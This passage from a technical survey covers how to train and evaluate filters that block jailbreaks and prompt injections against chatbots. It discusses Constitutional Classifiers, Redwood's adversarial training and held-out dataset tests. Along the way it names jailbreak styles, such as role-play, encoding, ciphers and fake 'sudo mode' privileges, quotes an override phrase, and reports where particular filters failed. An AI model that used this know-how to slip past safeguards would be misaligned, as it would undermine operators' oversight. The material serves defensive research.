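3. The chatbot receives this new prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

Suppose a prompt sets up an elaborate play in which a character explains how to make a poison. The answer contains the recipe, so the inferred prompt is probably a plain request for it, which the chatbot is more likely to refuse. The attacker can control the inferred prompt only through the answer.

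This method disrupts ordinary requests less than round-trip translation does, because a user whose request passes receives an answer to their exact words. A harmless request can still fail if the inferred prompt sounds more harmful than the original. For example, a novelist's question about how a detective would identify a poison might be reconstructed as a question about which poisons are hard to detect. The method also needs up to three model runs instead of one, and the user must wait for all of them before seeing any of the answer.

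Backtranslation needs no jailbreak examples, but it relies on the chatbot refusing plainly worded harmful requests and on the answer revealing what was requested. If the attacker asks for an encoded reply, the prompt inferred from it may be as obscure as the original.

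## Building the training set for a prompt filter

A translator can learn from clean inputs alone, but a prompt filter usually needs harmful examples as well, because a forbidden request can be ordinary, fluent English and clean text doesn't show which topics an operator wants to block. The harmful examples can be attacks that people wrote or the operator collected during use, openly harmful requests, or prompts that a language model generates from written rules.

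Attacks written by people are the most realistic, but they are slow to produce and show only what worked against an earlier system. Openly harmful requests are easy to collect and do not fit the filter to any particular attack. However, they help only if a disguised request resembles the plain one in a way the filter can detect. Prompts generated by a language model can cover every rule in any quantity, and each comes with a label, but they may differ from those of real attackers.

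### Attacks written by people

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at the nonprofit Redwood Research. A language model read three sentences of a fan-fiction story and wrote a fourth, and a filter had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The filter checked the model's output instead of a user's prompt, but the researchers faced the same choice of training data.

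The training set began with 166,210 story snippets, about 10% of which people had labelled as injurious. Attacks were then added in three rounds, and a new filter was trained after each.

- Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand. They could check the filter's score, and they submitted a snippet when it scored as safe but they believed it described an injury.
- GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased the contractors' snippets. The researchers added 12,514 paraphrases that the filter had accepted.
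- Contractors produced another 4,904 snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements.

In each round, the researchers removed one original snippet for every new one they added, so any improvement had to come from the kind of data rather than the amount. Attacks made up about 11% of the final training set. The table shows the average time contractors needed to find a snippet that fooled the filter.

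| | Original filter | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adding the attacks did not make the filter worse on ordinary stories, where every version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. All versions also blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets. A story generator can write another sentence when one is blocked, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be close to useless.

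Twenty-six minutes is still not long for a determined attacker. The contractors' successful attacks became milder, with injuries that were often only implied. But when the researchers attacked the filter themselves, they found failures with direct injuries, partly because they used different methods. Training on the contractors' attacks probably protected best against similar attacks.

The experiment also shows why someone has to check the labels. The contractors' paraphrases were supposed to contain injuries, but other people who labelled them found injuries in only 21%. This makes sense because a paraphrase that lost the injury was more likely to get past the filter, and the researchers kept only those that did. Labelling every paraphrase as injurious would have made about four in five labels wrong. With the right labels, the paraphrases without injuries became useful examples of harmless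 text that resembles an attack.

Labour is the main limit on this source. At 20 minutes each, 1,492 attacks would take about 500 hours. A collection of past attacks may also generalise poorly. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to resist attacks that had already succeeded, but the resistance did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code.

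### Openly harmful requests

At the other extreme, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained without any jailbreaks. The detector protects models that read both images and text. It uses the protected model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces while processing a prompt, so it runs after the model has read the prompt but before it answers.

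1. For each layer, a simple linear classifier learns to tell harmful requests from safe ones. This took 100 pairs of prompts for training and another 100 for validation. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public collection of 520, and the safe ones from a set of questions about pictures.
2. The detector turns each new prompt into a list of probabilities, one from each layer whose classifier was accurate enough in validation.
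3. An autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, learns to reconstruct these lists for 320 safe prompts. If it reconstructs a new prompt's list badly, the detector treats the prompt as an attack.

This works because disguising a harmful request doesn't completely hide it in the model's inner layers, so the detector doesn't have to learn what a particular disguise looks like. On average, jailbreaks scored lower than openly harmful requests but higher than safe prompts.

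Averaged over six attacks, the detector's AUC was 0.982 on the model LLaVA, 0.984 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.971 on CogVLM. The best competing detector on each model scored 0.823, 0.941 and 0.829. Liang and colleagues then replaced AdvBench with HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests, and the averages barely moved on the first two models:

| Protected model | Trained on AdvBench | Trained on HarmBench |
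|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.9820 | 0.9844 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.9838 | 0.9842 |
| CogVLM | 0.9705 | 0.9848 |

Despite its AUC of 0.98, the detector would miss many attacks in use. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught 48.7% of attacks on LLaVA, 76.4% on Qwen2.5-VL and 71.7% on CogVLM. It caught no attacks of one type, MML, on any of the three models, even though its AUC for MML on LLaVA was 0.96. If the highest-scoring 4% of harmless prompts score above every attack, the AUC can still be 0.96, but a threshold that blocks only 1% of harmless prompts will let every attack through.

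The safe test prompts also came from a different dataset than the attacks, so the detector may have partly been telling the datasets apart instead of detecting attacks. The next section covers this kind of shortcut feature. Liang and colleagues did not test attackers who deliberately manipulate the activations.

### How realistic the public datasets are

Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench have the same faults. If they are right, the swap from the first to the second is weaker evidence than it seems. Both researchers work at Labelbox, which sells training data, so they have some commercial interest in finding fault with free datasets, but their measurements are easy to check.

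The main criticism of AdvBench and HarmBench is that their requests make their bad intent obvious. Phrases such as "steal sensitive information" and "without getting caught" recur, although someone who wanted help with a crime would rarely put it that way. The requests also repeat one another. In AdvBench, more than 45% are nearly identical to another request, at a similarity score of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench has far fewer duplicates, with 16% at the same threshold, against 3.5% for its comparison sample.

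Golchin and Wetter then rewrote the requests to be more realistic and tried them on ten chatbots. The average attack success rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54% for AdvBench and from 10.55% to 79.10% for HarmBench. A language model judged which answers were harmful and whether they still served the original purpose, so the exact figures depend on its judgement, but the increases are large enough that they would remain even with many grading errors.

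These results concern chatbots, but a filter trained on the same data could easily fail in the same way. It might learn to flag words like "steal" and "hack", then miss a calmly worded harmful request and block a security trainer who uses those words. A test set drawn from the same collection would not reveal these errors. Duplicates make the problem worse, because a random split puts near-copies of the training requests into the test set. Golchin and Wetter removed duplicates from AdvBench at a threshold of 0.9, which left 207 of its 520 requests.

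### Writing the rules and generating the examples

Openly harmful requests show a filter what to block but say little about what to allow. Sharma and colleagues wrote rules for both. In the constitution for their chemical-weapons filter, the forbidden part covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the chemicals on the strictest list of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading controls on their sale. The harmless part is much longer and has three groups of topics:

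- harmless chemistry, such as school experiments, batteries and cleaning products
- harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as fake IDs and phishing scams
- harmless requests on other subjects, such as workout plans and movie reviews

The training set labels phishing scams as harmless because this filter only needs to catch requests about chemical weapons. Claude's own safety training covers other harmful requests. Putting phishing in the harmless group means the filter has to learn what distinguishes a request about chemical weapons, instead of flagging anything that seems harmful.

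Some entries in the third group use words from the forbidden rules in harmless contexts, such as "purification of natural gas" and "ordering a product on Amazon". These are benign near-misses, harmless prompts similar enough to harmful ones that a crude filter would block them. Without them, a filter could do well in training by blocking any prompt that contains the word "purification".

Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into training data as follows:

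1. A language model trained to be helpful, without the usual training to refuse, writes prompts for each rule. It also writes harmful and harmless replies, which the output classifier needs. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Further programs vary the prompts and replies. They translate them, paraphrase them, change the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot) and rewrite them in known jailbreak styles, separately or in combination.
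3. In automated red teaming, a language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks around the forbidden prompts. Some are very long, and some extend over several turns of conversation.
4. The researchers add a benign pool, a fixed collection of harmless prompts from outside this process, to reduce false positives. Contractors supplied the pool, and it contains no real conversations with Claude.

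The third step improved the prototype, but the researchers left it out of the later chemical-weapons version because many of the supposedly benign prompts it produced were too close to the forbidden topics. A prompt that resembles a forbidden request is useful as a benign example only if it is clearly permitted, because a harmful request labeled harmless trains the filter to let attacks through. Sharma and colleagues also warn that weak generated attacks can make a filter worse, and recommend checking that each one gets a harmful answer from a model with no safeguards.

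The filter judges prompts by their content, with one deliberate exception. It blocks any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher or other form of encrypted communication, even if the hidden message is harmless. This removes a difficult class of attacks but also blocks some people who enjoy puzzles. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a chemical-weapons filter on a general chatbot, but the rule would be too broad for a programming assistant.

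### What the harmless rules contributed

Harmless examples can improve a filter's robustness to attacks, though their more obvious use is to reduce false positives. Sharma and colleagues trained filters with and without the data from the harmless rules, keeping the benign pool in both cases, and found that the data improved robustness by over 40%.

Training on near-misses probably helps the filter catch attacks because it lets the operator set a lower threshold. Suppose a filter gives some harmless chemistry questions scores as high as 0.8 (these numbers are invented). The operator has to set the threshold above 0.8 to avoid blocking them, so an attack that scores 0.6 gets through. If training on near-misses brings the harmless questions down to 0.3, the operator can lower the threshold to 0.4 and block the same attack, even though it still scores 0.6.

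Removing any one of the three harmless groups made the filters worse, and no group was clearly the most important for both the input and output filters. The researchers could also reduce false positives by finding topics that a filter wrongly blocked, adding them to the harmless rules, and retraining.

The finished filters still wrongly blocked many expert questions. They blocked 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, compared with 1.50% of those in MMLU, a general knowledge test. Of the chemistry questions people had asked a chatbot, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the filters blocked another 3.4%. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so better training data is only part of the solution.

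The starting model also affects how well a filter learns the rules. Filters built from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, did better than filters built from a finished chatbot. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had already learned a broader idea of harm, such as treating all talk of explosives as dangerous, and that this conflicted with the filter's narrower rules.

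### Separate tests of two different filters

The results often quoted together for Constitutional Classifiers come from different systems. The automated tests used the later chemical-weapons version. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement reports that the filters reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference of 19 conversations that was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%.

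The 4.4% may slightly overstate the filter's performance, since Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset while keeping false positives within set limits. They also wrote both the training and test attacks, though they reserved some techniques for testing.

The 3,000 hours of human testing used the earlier prototype, which had rules for biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 took an active part, for rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

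That result is strong partly because the filter refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which left attackers few prompts that would get through. A follow-up test on a sample of the participants' prompts is more useful for choosing training data. With Claude's ordinary safety training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. The input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output filter reduced it to 0.5%, so most of the benefit came from the input filter.

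The public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test, because people tried to break a chemical-weapons filter of the newer kind. Over seven days, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another's borderline. Participants had some help that real attackers would lack. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. Even so, filters that had done well against synthetic attacks failed within a week against motivated people.

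### The 2026 version

Anthropic built the training data for its next version in much the same way. Cunningham and colleagues let the filter read Claude's answer along with the prompt, and they reduced the computation the system needs by adding a probe, a linear classifier that reads Claude's own activations. The probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then averages the two scores.

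Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their examples and found that more did not help, whereas the language-model filters in the 2025 work kept improving with more data. A probe has relatively little to learn because Claude has already done most of the interpretation of the text. Although the probe and the larger classifier learned from the same kind of data, they tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone.

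Each conversation in the training set has a single label, but a harmful one may begin with several harmless paragraphs. If every word counted equally in training, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the words the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it could score the opening as harmless without a penalty.

The next table compares the versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

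| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Filter that reads prompt and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Same, with a cheaper filter first | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is certain, but the security gain is less so. At the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. Testers would then find one or none by chance about 12% of the time, even if every attempt were independent. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the rewards for testers changed.

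Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing. Outside experts found some for the version in the third row, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that figure is the 0.38-point increase from 2025, which came from a different filter and a small sample. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the larger classifiers did. Unsurprisingly, Anthropic's ideas for future work include targeted examples near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content.

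### Whether new jailbreaks are combinations of old ones

Generating attacks from known styles makes more sense if future attacks will use the same styles. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) proposes something similar, that new jailbreaks recombine known skills. If that is right, a defender who covers the skills and enough of their combinations should be ready for many attacks nobody has tried yet.

Some evidence supports the idea. Anthropic's list of the most successful strategies in its public demonstration contains only familiar kinds, such as role-play and encoding. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) suggests that many types of jailbreak work through similar mechanisms inside the model. However, in experiments on Google's Gemma-7B-IT, different attack methods exploited different features of the prompt.

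In the most relevant test for a filter, Sharma and colleagues built attacks by combining basic techniques, and 5,681 of the attacks used techniques that they had kept out of the training data. Input filters did worse on these than on familiar techniques, but the gap was smaller for larger filters. So the training helped with new techniques, though less than examples of those techniques would have.

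Even if the hypothesis is true, it is less useful than it seems. The person who beat the public demonstration got past a filter whose training data already included known jailbreak styles and combinations of them. There are also many combinations to cover. Twenty techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so 100 examples of each pair and group would take 133,000 prompts, before considering the order in which an attacker applies the techniques.

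The hypothesis is also hard to disprove if "skill" is defined loosely. Almost any jailbreak combines known skills if "hiding the purpose of the request" counts as one. A fair test would fix the list of skills on a certain date, train a filter on combinations of them, and measure how well it handles attacks invented later. The hypothesis is a good reason to include combinations in the training data, but it gives little reason to expect them to make a filter safe until such tests give good results.

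### A worked example

The following illustrative training set, with invented numbers, is for a general chatbot whose operator wants to block requests for help getting into other people's online accounts. The operator starts by writing rules that pair each forbidden topic with a similar permitted one.

| Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Getting into another person's account without permission | Recovering one's own account |
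| Tricking someone into revealing a password | Teaching employees to recognise such tricks |
| Using other people's leaked passwords | Checking whether one's own password has leaked |
| Secretly reading a partner's messages | Setting up parental controls for a young child |

Some prompts don't clearly belong in either column, such as one from a security tester who claims to have a company's permission. The filter cannot check that claim, so the operator has to decide how to treat it before generating any data. If the operator can't decide, leaving such prompts out is better than labeling them inconsistently.

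A language model then writes prompts for each rule, and other programs rewrite many of them in known attack styles. The full set has 100,000 prompts.

| Prompts | Number | Label | Reason for including them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forbidden requests | 8,000 | Harmful | Teach the topic without tying it to any disguise |
| Forbidden requests in one attack style | 14,000 | Harmful | Cover role-play, encoding, translation and other known styles |
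| Forbidden requests in two styles at once | 6,000 | Harmful | Cover some of the combinations an attacker might try |
| Attacks written by human testers | 2,000 | Harmful | Show what a language model would not think of |
| Plain near-misses | 10,000 | Harmless | Stop the filter from blocking every mention of passwords |
| Near-misses in the same attack styles | 20,000 | Harmless | Stop the filter from treating the style itself as an attack |
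| Ordinary prompts | 30,000 | Harmless | Represent real traffic, including code, tables and other languages |
| Unrelated prompts in attack styles | 10,000 | Harmless | Allow games, fiction and encoded text on other subjects |

The training set is balanced to make it hard for the filter to classify prompts by topic or style instead of by what the user is asking for. It contains 30,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless prompts about accounts, so the topic alone does not predict the label. Among the generated prompts about accounts in an attack style, 20,000 are harmful and 20,000 are harmless, so the style doesn't predict it either. The training data for the prompt-injection filter described earlier lacked this balance, because encoded text appeared only in attacks.

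Human attacks are only 2% of the set because they take so long to produce. At Redwood's initial rate of 20 minutes each, 2,000 would take nearly 670 hours. The operator could get more use out of them by showing each one to the filter several times during training, much as Ziegler and colleagues repeated injurious snippets up to five times.

Before training, the operator should remove near-duplicates and check that the rewritten requests still have the right labels. The model that writes the plain requests should use the language of real users, since a set full of words like "steal" would have the same fault as AdvBench. It also makes sense to keep at least one attack style out of training, to test how the filter handles a new one.

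Harmful prompts are 30% of this set but might be one in 10,000 in real traffic, so the operator shouldn't read the filter's score as the probability that a prompt is harmful. The operator should set the threshold using a separate sample of harmless traffic. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, a sample of 50,000 prompts would leave 50 above the threshold, enough for a reasonable estimate, while a sample of 1,000 would leave only one.

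The operator should measure false positives on near-misses separately, because near-misses are too rare to affect the overall rate much. If they make up 0.5% of traffic and the filter blocks a tenth of them, those refusals add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, even though people locked out of their own accounts would be refused one time in ten.

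## Testing on attacks left out of training

Nobody can test a filter on an attack that doesn't exist yet. The nearest substitute is to treat a known attack as unknown, by leaving it out of training and measuring how well the filter copes with it. The result depends heavily on what else the defender leaves out, so it makes sense to run three tests and retrain the filter for each:

1. Shuffle all the examples, train on most of them and test on the rest.
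2. Leave out one attack family, train on everything else and test on that family. Repeat for each family.
3. Leave out one whole dataset, including any harmless prompts in it, and test on that. Repeat for each dataset.

Suppose that some of the role-play jailbreaks in a collection come from a forum where most posts begin with the same greeting. After a random split, the filter can catch them by recognising either the role-play or the greeting. If the defender leaves all role-play out of training, the filter can still recognise the greeting, which it learned from the forum's other jailbreaks. Leaving out the forum's posts instead removes the greeting from training, but the filter can still learn role-play from other sources. A filter can therefore pass either of the last two tests and fail the other. The random split mainly catches filters that have learned very little. None of the three tests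 involves an attacker who adapts to the filter.

The defender must also not use the left-out data to choose the model or the threshold. Trying twenty filters and keeping the one that does best on the left-out attack is in effect training on that attack.

### Held-out attacks on images

In 2019, most researchers tested image defences against the same $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ attacks they had trained on. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six other attacks that they advise defenders not to train on. Two are versions of existing attacks: Elastic, which bends the image, and an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of all the pixel changes. The four new ones are JPEG, which alters the image in its compressed form, Fog and Snow, which draw weather over it, and Gabor, which covers it with patterned noise.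 The attacker uses gradients to adjust the fog or snowflakes until the classifier makes a mistake, which does much more harm than adding random fog or snow.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compare each defence with one that knew the attack in advance:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

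Here $\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)$ is the defence's accuracy under attack $A$ at strength $\varepsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)$ is the best accuracy obtained at that strength by training on $A$ itself. Suppose a defence scores 80, 65, 45, 30, 15 and 5% at the six strengths, which total 240, and the models trained on the attack score 84, 82, 78, 70, 54 and 32%, which total 400. The UAR is then $100 \times 240/400 = 60$. The benchmark's overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR over the six attacks.

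Testing at several strengths matters because a model trained on $\ell_2$ changes seemed to resist mild bending well but failed when the bending got stronger. In a plain-language account of the method, OpenAI (2019) warned that testing too narrow a range of strengths can reverse the conclusions.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Some of their results follow, with the $\ell_\infty$ limits in units of 1/255.

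| Training attack | Clean accuracy | UAR against $\ell_\infty$ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both, limits 16 and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training against larger $\ell_\infty$ changes made the model better against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but worse against the six others, so a researcher who tested only on $\ell_\infty$ would have chosen the wrong model. Training on both standard attacks took twice the computation of $\ell_2$ training alone and added 0.2 points. Models trained on one of the test attacks scored above 80 against it, far ahead of even the best standard defence.

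In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a much larger version of the benchmark, with nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. The score is now the average accuracy under eight of these attacks, including one that overlays wood-grain rings and one that scatters coloured polygons. Researchers can tune a defence on the other eleven without using the attacks that count towards the score.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average, eight attacks | Worst single attack |
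|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against $\ell_\infty$ | 54.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained against $\ell_2$ | 56.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ViT-base, trained against $\ell_\infty$ | 76.8% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

DINOv2 did best despite having no adversarial training, which suggests that a better general-purpose model can help as much as attack examples. Kaufmann and colleagues also found that combining methods helped. On CIFAR-10, adding the image-mixing technique PixMix to $\ell_\infty$ training raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy rose too. The variation regularisation of Dai and colleagues raised another defence's score from 26.2% to 29.5% on a 100-class test.

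However, an average over attacks can overstate robustness, because it gives the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one at random. An attacker who knew which attack worked best would reduce DINOv2's accuracy to 14.2%, and one who could choose a different attack for each image would reduce it further. These models are all classifiers, but a defender could run the same attacks on a translator and classifier together.

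### Leaving out one dataset of prompts at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies the third test to prompt filters. The study combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless prompts include emails from Enron and general questions and instructions. The filter is a linear probe that reads a language model's activations at the end of the user's message.

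Fomin first used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data randomly into fifths and tests on each fifth once. On the model Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then ran a leave-one-dataset-out test, which holds out one whole dataset in each round (17 rounds, with two similar datasets merged), and the AUC fell to 0.912. This means that a random malicious prompt scored below a random harmless one in about 8.8% of pairings, up from about 0.4% in the first test.

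The same thing happened with the other models:

| Model that the probe reads | Cross-validation AUC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded figures in the last row differ by 16.9. The four probes scored almost the same in cross-validation, so those scores would not have helped anyone choose between them.

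The results for single datasets varied much more. Compared with a test on prompts from a familiar source, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on SafeGuard but by 25.4 on Jayavibhav, both mixed collections. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench when that dataset was left out of training, but only 42.8% of HarmBench when that one was, although both consist of harmful requests and the other stayed in training each time. It also caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The average is therefore of little use to a defender protecting an agent that uses such tools.

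### How a filter learns the dataset instead of the attack

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. In such a dataset, anything that identifies the source also reveals the label. Every prompt in Mosscap, the password-extraction set, is an attack and comes with the same instructions telling the chatbot to guard a secret password. A filter can classify them all correctly by recognising those instructions, without learning anything about how people extract passwords. It would then flag an innocent question to any chatbot with similar instructions.

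The Enron emails may show the reverse problem. The probe classified 99.2% of them correctly when trained on other Enron emails, but wrongly flagged 17.4% when Enron was left out of training. Many of the remaining training emails contained prompt injections, so the probe had probably learned to associate the email format with attacks.

Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from, to test how easy the sources are to recognise. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. Its inputs were features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each number represents one recognisable concept, such as role-play or foreign text. With the raw activations as input instead, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time.

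Fomin then looked for the features that a filter uses as shortcuts. A linear filter gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$, and training it again without dataset $i$ gives a new weight $w_j^{(-i)}$. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

The next table works this out for two invented features. One responds to email headers and the other to phrases like "ignore your instructions".

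| Dataset left out | Weight, email headers | Ratio | Weight, "ignore your instructions" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | | 1.5 | |
| A | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| B | 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.80 |

The email feature has a retention of 0.15, because almost all its weight depended on dataset C. The other feature has a retention of 0.80, so it predicts attacks in much the same way whichever dataset is left out. Retention would be negative if leaving out a dataset turned a sign of attack into a sign of harmlessness.

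Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off, and the Llama figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Simply comparing how often features are active on attacks and on harmless prompts would not have found all the shortcuts. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active much more often on attacks, which normally suggests a useful feature, but one of these six lost 97% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out.

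A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains password extraction, a feature that correctly recognises password extraction will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. The score is useful for finding features worth inspecting, but someone still has to look at the prompts that activate them.

### Fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies. Four gave more weight to certain examples to balance the datasets, the attack categories or the two labels, but none of these improved accuracy on left-out datasets. Adversarial training against a second network that guesses the dataset raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but the result was unstable from run to run. This method is similar to the one for hiding an attack's identity from an image translator. Deleting the shortcut features raised accuracy by 0.7 points on Gemma.

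The seventh remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Detection rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to identify attacks, so removing it can make attacks harder to detect.

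It is also unclear how much of the gap the shortcuts cause. Deleting the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

All seven remedies reuse the same collection of prompts, which contains no harmless prompt with Mosscap's instructions. Writing such prompts, or collecting them from real users, seems more promising than further reweighting, but Fomin did not test it. Adding them may still not be enough, since the gap averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that already contained both harmless prompts and attacks.

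### Why held-out tests disagree

Other researchers have left attack types or sources out of training, and their results ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. The differences come largely from which data stayed in training and what the filter had to predict.

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues report the best results in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025). They trained a BERT classifier on all but one type of jailbreak and tested it on the missing type, repeating this for five types. The AUC was 0.99 or higher every time. The classifier missed none of the prompts that claim to switch on a "sudo mode" with unrestricted access, 4% of the role-play prompts and 8% of those that make an ethical appeal.

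However, three of the five types were variants of one strategy, in which the user claims special privileges for the model, so leaving out one of them left two similar types in the training data. Ethical appeals had no similar type there, and the classifier missed more of them than of any other type. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled only a few hundred jailbreaks by type, including just ten ethical appeals, and used other classifiers to label the rest, so some prompts of the left-out type may have remained in training under another label. Nearly all the prompts came from one earlier collection, so the test is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect jailbreaks from elsewhere.

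Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, got much worse results. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, producing 10,800 attempts, and trained probes on five language models to predict which attempts would succeed. On familiar methods, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and over 80% on three of the models. They then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted methods was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Only the probes on Ministral, a model with little safety training, did consistently better.

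They conclude that different methods succeed by exploiting different features of a prompt. A filter may still work on new methods, because its task is easier than the one their probes had. Every prompt in the dataset was a harmful request, so a probe could not succeed by recognising harmful topics and had to predict whether the disguise would work on a particular model. A filter can block an attack without making that prediction.

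Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested several lightweight classifiers based on how often words and strings of characters occur. When the training and test prompts came from a random mix of the same nine sources, the classifiers had F1 scores of about 0.96. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and 1 is perfect.) When the classifiers were trained on four sources and tested on the other five, every score was below 0.43, and they caught between 6% and 27% of attacks.

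The smaller classifier in the multi-stage system labelled 72% of the new attacks harmless with high confidence. The system sends a prompt to the larger model only when the classifier is uncertain, so the larger model never checked these attacks.

The split was unusually severe because it changed the kind of attack as well as the source. The training sources consist largely of disguised jailbreaks, while the test sources include AdvBench, HarmBench and other lists of plain harmful requests. A classifier that had learned the vocabulary of jailbreak templates would therefore find few familiar cues in the test prompts.

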